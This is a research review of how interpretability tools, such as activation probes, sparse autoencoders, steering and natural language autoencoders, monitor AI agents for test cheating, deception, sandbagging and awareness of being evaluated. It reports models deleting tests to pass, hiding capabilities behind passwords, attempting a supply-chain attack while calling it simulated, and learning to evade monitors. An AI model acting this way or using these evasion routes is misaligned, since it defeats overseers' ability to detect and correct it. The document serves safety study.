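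The best live probe, which reads activations while the agent writes, reached an AUROC of 0.987. This was no clear gain over a simple classifier that used 22 features of the finished files, such as whether a test case had disappeared, and reached 0.985. The classifier did better where the agent could edit the tests, and the probe did better where it could not. The comparison is slightly biased towards the classifier, because the judge who supplied most of the labels saw some of the same information. Combining the probe with the file features raised the AUROC to 0.997 and caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate. Probes that needed a second run of the model after the agent had finished reached up to 0.998, but took roughly four times as long as this combination. The live probe can also raise an alarm before the agent finishes, although its AUROC was only 0.949 three-quarters of the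 way through the final round.

The choice of training label affected detection far more than the choice of classifier. A shortcut attempt can fail, for instance when the agent deletes one test but another still catches the error. In runs with editable tests, the live probe detected shortcut attempts with an AUROC of 0.981 when its training labels covered all attempts, but 0.650 when they covered only successful ones. Several other detectors trained on successes scored well below 0.5, meaning they usually ranked honest runs as more suspicious than attempts to cheat.

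The original prompts told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so a monitor could have learned to recognise agents with permission to cheat. Jiang and colleagues checked this by removing the permission. Where the tests were read-only, the share of runs with shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%, or 37 runs in 4,000. With thresholds unchanged, the monitors caught 70% to 87% of those 37 runs and flagged at most 0.4% of honest runs. The live probe raised about 27 correct alarms and roughly four false ones. These results are encouraging, but the 37 cases came from only ten problems, and the researchers have not measured accuracy in deployed agents.

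The researchers also used the monitor's score as a penalty in training, which gives the model an incentive to evade the monitor. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. A penalty based on word frequencies worked at first, but the model then learned to write shortcuts with almost no comments, and cheating returned. An activation probe not used in that training still flagged 96% of those shortcuts. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire similarly uses probe signals to discourage cheating during training, so far only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

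Another way to test a probe is to intervene in the model. *Probing is not enough* proposes first checking that the probe isn't just detecting surface features of the text, then removing the probe's direction from the activations to see whether the behaviour stops, and adding it to see whether the behaviour starts. The procedure gave a positive result for a direction that other researchers had already shown to control refusals, so it can identify a direction that causes a behaviour. A negative result is less conclusive, because a probe can be a useful detector even if adding its direction changes little. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that the directions that best detected deception in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were not the ones that best produced it.

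### Probes for deception

Bajwa and Poesio describe an influential deception probe that Apollo Research trained in 2025. The researchers truncated true statements of fact and placed each one after a system prompt that called the assistant either honest or deceptive. The probe reads the same words in both versions, so it cannot use those words to tell them apart, but it may learn to recognise an instruction to deceive.

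von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. At first the false answers followed a prompt that set up the character, and the true answers followed an ordinary prompt. Most of the probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. The Apollo probe described above fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than chance, and a probe that relies on asking the model "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Two others barely changed.

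Another of their tests tells the model to put the sum of two numbers in square brackets. The correct answer disobeys this instruction by appearing in round brackets, while a wrong answer appears in square ones. Nearly every earlier probe scored far below chance, which suggests that they had learned to treat disobedience as dishonesty. The researchers then trained a new linear probe with added examples in which the instruction demands a false answer. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt, which is good evidence that the training data caused much of the failure.

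Researchers also disagree about which alarms are correct. When a model plays a medieval physician and states a false medical belief, von Klinski and colleagues count the statement as a lie, because the default assistant would contradict it. *Position* (2026) treats a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest, because they come from the character and involve no intent to manipulate. An alarm on this kind of role-play is correct under the first definition but a false positive under the second, so a developer has to choose a definition before any error rate means much. *Position* also reports frequent false alarms on sarcasm and on deceptive lines that the model was only reciting or translating, which few people would want a monitor to flag.

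Narrow training data seems to be a large part of the problem. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes trained on such data appear to rely on stylistic features, such as hedging and shorter answers, and that more varied data helps. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue for using a different probe for each kind of deception. In their experiments, a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while the best probe for each kind would have improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes using the test results, so the larger figure is closer to an upper limit than to an expected gain.

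Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, instead tried to train one general probe, using about 153,000 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. They defined its target narrowly, as statements the model believes to be false. They then applied the probe to agents that were given a legitimate task and, in some runs, a hidden harmful one. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

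On 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for sabotage by agents, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold of 1% false positives, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, which makes the rates somewhat optimistic. The probe also read activations that the hidden instruction had influenced, while the text monitor saw neither the system prompt nor the agent's reasoning. But the researchers counted the steps before sabotage began as harmless, so a probe that reacted only to the presence of the instruction would have lost accuracy.

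Their best evidence against the topic objection comes from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. Two such models gave identical denials of having a hidden goal, which were true for one model and false for the other. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. Since the visible text was the same, the probe must have used something inside the model. It was much weaker when training had tied the goal to one type of customer and a different type asked the question. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that context, so a probe for known falsehoods would have nothing to detect.

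All of these deception results come from datasets, role-play or staged tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for any deployment of potentially risky models, but warn that false positives may be a problem in deployment. On the longer runs of a second benchmark, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to keep false alarms down. A developer watching for unknown kinds of misconduct may not know what to ask about.

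### Probes for high-stakes situations

A high-stakes probe predicts whether an interaction could have serious consequences, such as when a user asks for help assessing the risk that a dam will fail. The probe is supposed to detect the setting, so the objection that probes respond to topic does not apply to it. But it does not measure whether the agent is behaving well. A developer would use it to decide which sessions to examine more closely.

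*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 for the best probe designs, about equal to language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the training data are pairs of low-stakes and high-stakes situations that GPT-4o wrote. One of the test sets consists of real conversations between people and an assistant, which GPT-4o also labelled. These results, too, come from datasets and not from a system in use.

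The probes are weaker at strict thresholds, which the average does not show. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught about 43% of high-stakes cases, while a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught about 55%. If a developer used such a probe at this threshold as the first stage of a cascade, more than half of the high-stakes sessions would never reach the second stage. A looser threshold would pass more of them to the second stage, but it would also pass along more ordinary sessions, and the second-stage monitor is more expensive to run.

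## Does looking inside a model beat reading its text?

A probe can detect misconduct accurately and still add nothing to what a good text classifier provides. A model computes its activations from text, so the full text contains, in principle, all the information the probe uses. Whether internal access helps in practice depends on what text the monitor receives and how much it can infer from it.

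### The information limit

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, puts the limit formally. Let O be all the text available when the monitor gives its verdict, A the activations, and Y whatever the monitor should predict, such as whether the agent's next action will be harmful. For a model with fixed weights, the activations are a fixed function of the text, A = f(O), and therefore

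I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning A would reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. It is zero because O determines A. Chance affects which words a model writes, but those words become part of O. Any alarm rule h that uses activations can be written as a rule about text, h(f(O)), so the best possible text rule is at least as good as the best possible activation rule.

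The best possible text rule may be impractical to build because it may have to repeat most of the model's computation. For example, a text classifier that counts English words can use almost none of the information in a Welsh request, even though the request contains everything needed to judge it. The model may already represent the request's meaning in a form that a linear probe can read.

The limit also assumes that the observer knows the model's weights. Training can put facts into the weights that a given transcript doesn't reveal, and an auditor can learn some of them from activations. This is how a probe could tell a false denial from an identical true one in the hidden-goal experiment described earlier.

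### What could still be gained, and how to show it

The best-supported advantage of looking inside a model over reading its text is lower cost, as the savings in Claude and Gemini show. The right test compares the cost of running two monitors at equal accuracy, or their accuracy at equal cost.

A probe might also need fewer labelled examples than a text classifier. Researchers could test this by training both on the same examples and comparing their accuracy as the number of examples grows. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports how accuracy changes with the number of examples for several probe designs, starting from a single positive (bad) example, and finds that probes on larger models tend to need fewer. The paper didn't test a text classifier, so it shows that probes can learn from little data but not that they need less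 than a text classifier does.

Probes may also give earlier warnings. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which probes often detected deception and high-stakes situations earlier than text classifiers did. A fair comparison runs both monitors on the same unfinished transcript. If the text monitor runs only after the answer is complete, part of the probe's lead comes from that delay, and running the text monitor more often might remove that part.

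Finally, a probe can make up for information the text monitor lacks, such as the system prompt, the agent's reasoning or relevant knowledge. Giving the monitor the missing information shows whether the probe's gain disappears. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of six models. They were intended for an overseer whose only text monitors are Chinese models that would not flag the same falsehoods. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by reading them, so the probes have an advantage only over text monitors that would miss these falsehoods.

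A successful probe doesn't always show that the model represents the property being probed. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) warn that a very flexible probe may succeed because of its own capacity to learn. One of the strongest probes in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. Whether the model represents the property matters little if the probe only has to raise alarms, but it matters a great deal if an auditor wants to claim that the model "knows" it is lying.

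### Monitors with and without internal access

A "white-box" monitor uses a model's internals as well as the text that a "black-box" monitor reads. Researchers call any resulting advantage the black-to-white performance boost. Parrack and colleagues measured this boost for deception probes in 2025. Hollinsworth and colleagues list that work among the studies in which probes matched or beat text monitors, but describe the overall record as mixed.

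On each of four tasks, Gao compared a monitor that used only text, one that used only activations, and one that used both. The table reports detection rates at a threshold intended to keep false alarms below 5%.

| What the monitor predicts | Measure | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | AUROC | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| | Detection rate | 38% | 50% | 64% |
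| Whether a model will refuse | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| | Detection rate | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | AUROC | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| | Detection rate | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Whether an agent will fail a web task | AUROC | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

Adding activations clearly helped on the first two tasks. On high-stakes requests, it raised the detection rate by 26 points, but the text monitor used only words and phrases. A stronger text monitor might well match that result, since a prompted 70-billion-parameter model had beaten probes on similar data at a strict threshold.

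The refusal result is stronger. The text monitor included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, while the probe read a Llama model with only 3 billion. About a fifth of the test requests also appeared in the training data, but on the remaining 762, the combined monitor still caught 8 percentage points more refusals than the text monitor. A likely reason is that refusal depends on the tendencies of the particular model, which a different model has to estimate.

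There was no gain for planted instructions, although we would expect one by the same reasoning. Of 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions, the text monitor caught two, the probe two, and the combination one. The web tasks had too few harmless cases to set a reliable threshold, and the difference in AUROC between text alone and the combination could be due to chance.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), by researchers at AISI, reports a harder test of deception probes. It compares Apollo's probe, a new probe that reads the model's activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", and a GPT-5.5 Pro judge that reads the model's answer and chain of thought. Results are given as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Guessing gives 0.5.

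When prompts told the models to lie, Apollo's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 and the new probe 0.81. The researchers then trained models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Apollo's probe fell to 0.52 and the new one to 0.65, while the judge reached 0.82. The judge had an advantage because the team kept only cases in which the chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of their drop in balanced accuracy probably came from thresholds that no longer fitted. The original work on Apollo's probe also had a threshold problem. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in its calibration code, and after they corrected it, the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from at least 96% to 73%.

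Better training data recovered much of the loss. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of these concealing models and one they had built, and reached an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight. They also tried a much simpler method, which was to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". This did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe, and it needs only the model's output probabilities. The test could not have shown that a probe beats reading the chain of thought, because the researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged.

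The probes did not always beat text monitors in the sabotage tests either. By AUROC, they won on only two of the three largest agents. The exception was different when measured by detection rate at 1% false positives. When the agent was Kimi K3, a text monitor built on GPT-6.1 Sol caught more sabotage than any probe, once the researchers counted the monitor's refusals and blocked requests as alarms.

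### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which a model could use to hide a dangerous capability. Access to the model's internals might help detect it, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have done better. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a contest that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two of the models were sandbagging. "Cedar", based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password. "Oak", built from the same large model, underperformed only on hacking challenges. To provoke false alarms, the red team gave two of the three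 harmless models odd habits, such as using double negatives or suddenly changing language. The third was the smaller Llama model with inactive layers added to make it look bigger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours and could not train the models. It classified only Oak correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit to deploy. In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. It identified Cedar as sandbagging and cleared one harmless model but missed Oak, so it classified two of the five models correctly.

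The table lists each method's outcome. The researchers tried the three starred methods only after they knew the answers, which makes success much easier.

| Method | What it uses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Text | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on harmless models |
| Prompting for better answers | Text | Harmless models often improved as much as sandbaggers |
| Having the model write the user's or system's messages | Text | Sandbaggers did not incriminate themselves more often |
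| Deception probes | Activations | Pointed to Cedar, but also reacted to odd phrasing |
| Sandbagging probes* | Activations | About as useful as deception probes, and missed Oak |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Activations | Found some suspicious features, with a risk of false alarms |
| Adding noise to the weights* | Weights | Small and inconsistent improvements |
| Training on the tested task | Weights | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, but some harmless models improved too |
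| Training on a different task | Weights | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Weights | No improvement |

Reading text failed because the red team had trained Cedar to match the small model's word probabilities, so its mistakes looked like honest ones. Cedar scored high on the deception probes across many tests, and later analysis found that the scores dropped when someone supplied the password. The probe scores were the most useful evidence in the first phase, but the blue team didn't rely on them. The same kind of probe also fired on double negatives, and the team couldn't establish what it was detecting.

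Training on the tested task worked best. The blue team fine-tuned each model on a single correct solution and looked for an unusually large improvement. Cedar improved sharply. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, which would have gained 35 percentage points on the hacking challenges. One harmless model also gained 10 points on a science test, so the team kept accusing it of sandbagging. Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it, and Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train on correct examples of the tested task in the short term, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

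The contest was somewhat easier for the probes than for the text methods. The rules let the red team train its models to defeat text-based monitoring but not detectors that read the internals. Cedar and Oak had also learned to underperform without having to reason about it, so their chains of thought contained no evidence of it. However, a model with a clearer internal representation of its underperformance might have been easier to probe. The contest had only five models in the main game and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

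### Sparse autoencoder features against plain probes

A plain probe is hard to interpret because the individual numbers in an activation rarely correspond to anything a person can recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns each activation into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People, or more often language models, then describe each feature from the text that activates it. A probe can use these features instead of the raw numbers.

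The information limit also applies to the autoencoder's features. The autoencoder computes them from the activations, so they cannot add information and may lose some. They could still make a pattern easier to learn.

In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets and found that sparse autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage, as Spanioli and David (2026) recount in *GATEWATCH*. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar limitations the same year. Computing the features also takes extra processing, which weakens the main practical argument for probes.

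GateWatch, which appeared in November 2026, keeps the features but uses very few of them. It first reduces each feature to yes-or-no values: whether it was active at the last token, at any token, or at least twice. It then ranks these values by how differently they behave in the two classes,

r = | P(b = 1 | y = 1) − P(b = 1 | y = 0) |

where b is the yes-or-no value and y the label. A feature active in 70% of spam messages and 10% of other messages would score 0.6. From the top-ranked values, GateWatch builds a small logical rule out of AND, OR, NOT and XOR, the last of which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

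Spanioli and David tested it on 24 classification tasks with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Rules with at most five logical operations used 3.8 features on average and were right 80.5% of the time. A conventional probe with access to about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features reached 81.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The best plain activation probe reached 83.8%. The plain probe beat the conventional sparse autoencoder probe on 21 of the 24 tasks, so the negative finding from 2025 holds here too.

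GateWatch also had an advantage in this comparison, because it could use every layer and token while the other probes read only the last token at one layer. When limited to the same data, it fell 7.6 points behind the sparse autoencoder probe. It does best where the label depends on which concepts appear in the text, as in spam detection. On tasks about relations between sentences or ideas, it trailed by 5.6 points even with full access. Judging an agent's conduct often depends on such relations, for example between what the user authorised and what the agent did, and nobody has yet tested GateWatch on live agents.

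Each GateWatch rule takes about 26 KiB of memory, compared with roughly 113 MiB for the conventional sparse autoencoder probe, although discarding that probe's unused features would shrink it to about 1.8 MiB. A server running 1,000 GateWatch rules at once kept 97–98% of its normal speed. Simple linear probes run with the same streaming method kept 95–96%, so readability is a better reason than speed for choosing GateWatch over linear probes.

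### What a readable rule gives an auditor

Two monitors can have the same accuracy on a test set and fail on different cases in use. If a monitor's rule is readable, an auditor can often predict where it will fail. For example, one of GateWatch's spam rules was right 96.8% of the time, but it raises an alarm only when a feature related to handling media is active. That condition has no obvious connection with spam and may reflect a quirk of the dataset. An auditor who sees it can collect spam that doesn't involve media and measure how much the rule misses. Reading the 3,584 weights of a plain probe on the same model would not show an auditor where to look.

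An auditor can also check a small rule completely. Four yes-or-no inputs have only 16 possible combinations, so the auditor can look at every one and object to any that wrongly raises an alarm. A natural language autoencoder does not allow this check, because it translates single activations into text but does not give a decision rule.

Readability can also affect whether people act on a correct alarm. The sandbagging game required the blue team to support its accusations with evidence a referee could follow, and the team set aside a probe that was right about Cedar. A readable rule might have helped, but the sparse autoencoder results from the same game suggest that readable descriptions could also mislead. On the tests, the most active feature in the original, honest Llama model had a description about refusing unethical requests, which a suspicious auditor could easily have mistaken for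 a sign of sandbagging.

The logic of a GateWatch rule is exact, but a language model usually writes the descriptions of its features, and Spanioli and David warn that these are sometimes vague or wrong. They also have not tested whether people understand the rules better than a short list of a linear probe's most important features. Until someone does, an auditor should check each description against text that activates the feature before relying on it.

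## What has interpretability added to audits before release?

Developers audit a model before release by placing it in scenarios where it could misbehave and recording what it does. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which is a serious weakness of these audits. Interpretability can now partly measure that weakness. Anthropic has published the most detailed work, beginning in September 2025 with what it believed was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. Its experiments suggest that recognising a test explains some of the good behaviour in some tests, and its newer tools find signs of recognition that the model never mentions. It is much harder to show that these findings have changed what Anthropic released.

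### How often models suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model, so the finding also bears on it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected.

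To measure how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, an auditor could set aside the runs in which it mentions one. This stops working if every mention counts as suspicion, even though a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it. At Mythos 5.2's rate, 100 runs would leave four. If the model behaved well in all four, its true rate of misbehaviour without suspicion could still be as high as about 53%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs the limit would fall to about 7%, but the 40 remaining runs would be unrepresentative because they would come from the scenarios that look least like tests. The method also fails if a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as already doing so.

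Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* summarises a November 2026 comparison of tests with real use. Models that do a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how someone will test or grade them) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. Its experiments suggest that what a model thinks the test is for helps explain the gap. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing models, though not for estimating how often they respect warnings in production.

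AISI saw a more serious case in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real, uninvolved people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

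Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. More tests in which the models behave well would not settle the disagreement. An experimenter would have to change only that awareness, which steering attempts to do.

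### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Steering means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. Before steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its audit, Anthropic had to find directions that might represent awareness of being tested. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared its features in the final model with those in an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On misalignment tests, the features that grew most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussion of AI safety. For one set of tests, the team measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. The features barely changed on ordinary documents.

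The team took these four features and added six more that seemed related. It also derived four directions from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes the assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second describes it as having a conversation with a user. The direction is the difference between the model's activations at the last token of each prompt:

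v = h(testing) − h(conversation)

To suppress a direction, the researchers subtracted a multiple of it at every token,

h′ = h − α·v

where α sets the strength. Too small a value has no visible effect, and too large a value makes the model incoherent. The researchers chose the strength by trial and error and excluded garbled transcripts.

Their main test had 100 scenarios that tempt an agent to act badly for its own benefit, such as by deleting evidence of its misconduct. They also tested for research sabotage and financial crime. The table shows the highest rate of misaligned actions produced by suppressing any one direction, and includes the older Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

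| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, suppressed | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the tempting scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Only some directions led to misaligned actions, and for most the rate was 5% or less. As a control, the team suppressed ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by less and led to no misaligned actions. If each control ran on all 100 prompts, that is none in 1,000 responses, so the highest rates are unlikely to be due to chance.

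The comparison with Sonnet 4 roughly shows how much of the newer model's improvement depends on recognising tests. On the tempting scenarios, suppression reversed eight or nine of the 11 percentage points of improvement. On research sabotage, it reversed only a few points out of more than 40. These estimates use the most effective of 14 directions, which tends to exaggerate the effect, but a better direction might have reversed more. Anthropic concludes that awareness accounts for part of the improvement on certain tests.

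Suppression had a stronger effect on the early snapshot. On the tempting scenarios, suppressing some directions raised the snapshot's rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic infers that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to awareness.

The team then tried suppression in 50 longer audits, in which another model plays the user and sets up the situation. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mining operation. Normally it identified the scenario as a test and declined to take part. With the feature for fake or suspicious content suppressed, it kept maximising production after learning that contaminated water was poisoning people nearby. Suppressing that feature, or the direction separating fictional from real scenarios, increased several kinds of bad behaviour clearly more than suppressing random features did. The bad behaviour was mostly going along with harmful instructions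 and leading scenarios, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles, without the model intending to fool anyone.

### Could steering create the bad behaviour?

A steered model is in a state that ordinary text might never produce, so the steering itself may cause the misbehaviour. Anthropic raises this possibility about one transcript in which the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Unsteered models usually reason aloud when they misbehave in these scenarios, and the steering may have degraded that ability.

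The random features are the main evidence against this objection, since they show that a push of the same size is not enough to cause misaligned actions. But the sizes match only for the directions from the autoencoder. The researchers did not standardise the four prompt-pair directions in the same way, so the random features are weaker evidence about those.

A direction could also represent something besides awareness of tests. If it partly represented a disposition to behave ethically, removing it would cause bad behaviour even in a model that acts the same whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct and the features do not appear to encode ethics, but cannot rule it out.

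The team also checked whether the four original features matter without steering. It sampled ten responses from the early snapshot to each of the 100 tempting scenarios and examined the responses that did not mention a test. The features only weakly predicted which of these responses were misaligned, so they seem to play a small natural role in the model's behaviour.

Anthropic used better-matched controls in its April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview. An automated process wrote the prompt pairs for three directions: recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when nobody is watching. The control directions came from similarly structured pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. The steering strength was a tenth of the model's typical activation size, roughly the highest at which its output stayed coherent.

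Suppression again reduced mentions of tests and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly by making the model cooperate more with people trying to misuse it. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview, so they are only indirect evidence about the version it gave to partners.

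The same audit showed that an auditor who tests a feature at only one strength could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what it does. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials that it could use to get around an obstacle. Weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped the search because the model never considered it. Moderately strengthening the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a feature made bad behaviour more common, while a larger increase made it rarer.

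### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text, so an auditor doesn't have to know which concept to look for, as steering requires. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one of its input tokens and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from and tries to compute the original activation from the description.

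Training reduces the average reconstruction error,

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z the verbalizer's description and R(z) the reconstructor's attempt to recover h. The team reports success as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means perfect recovery. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression.

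This objective does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text turned to gibberish while reconstruction improved. The team now first trains both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalises the verbalizer for drifting too far. To check for a private code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

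The descriptions are still often wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Statements about general themes were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes. But they could check only statements about the text the model had read, and these patterns may not hold for statements about what the model "believes". The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may also infer things that the activation does not contain.

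For this reason, the researchers check important readings with another method. In one test, a rigged tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 a result of 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis, which traces how features influence an output, confirmed that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result.

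### Awareness that models do not mention

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. To measure this, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if an automatic grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

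Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal coding work, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test, so an auditor who read only the transcripts would have recorded no awareness. But with only two flags in 50 transcripts, the true noise level could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

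Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed in the expected direction. Steering towards awareness raised it on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

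The steering check is partly circular. If a researcher adds a "testing" direction to the activations, a tool that reads those activations should report a test whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Rewriting the prompts is a more independent check, but it also removes the exam-question format. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness only name the benchmark that a question resembles, and a model can recognise the style of a chemistry exam without behaving differently.

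The measure also misses a lot. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected less awareness than was explicit in the model's output, because a random sample of 50 tokens often excludes the few relevant sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

It would be easier to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The researchers argue that the model might then notice clues it had missed the first time, or might lie. These concerns are reasonable, but the researchers did not compare the two methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a plain question detected lies about as well as their probe, so the comparison seems worth making.

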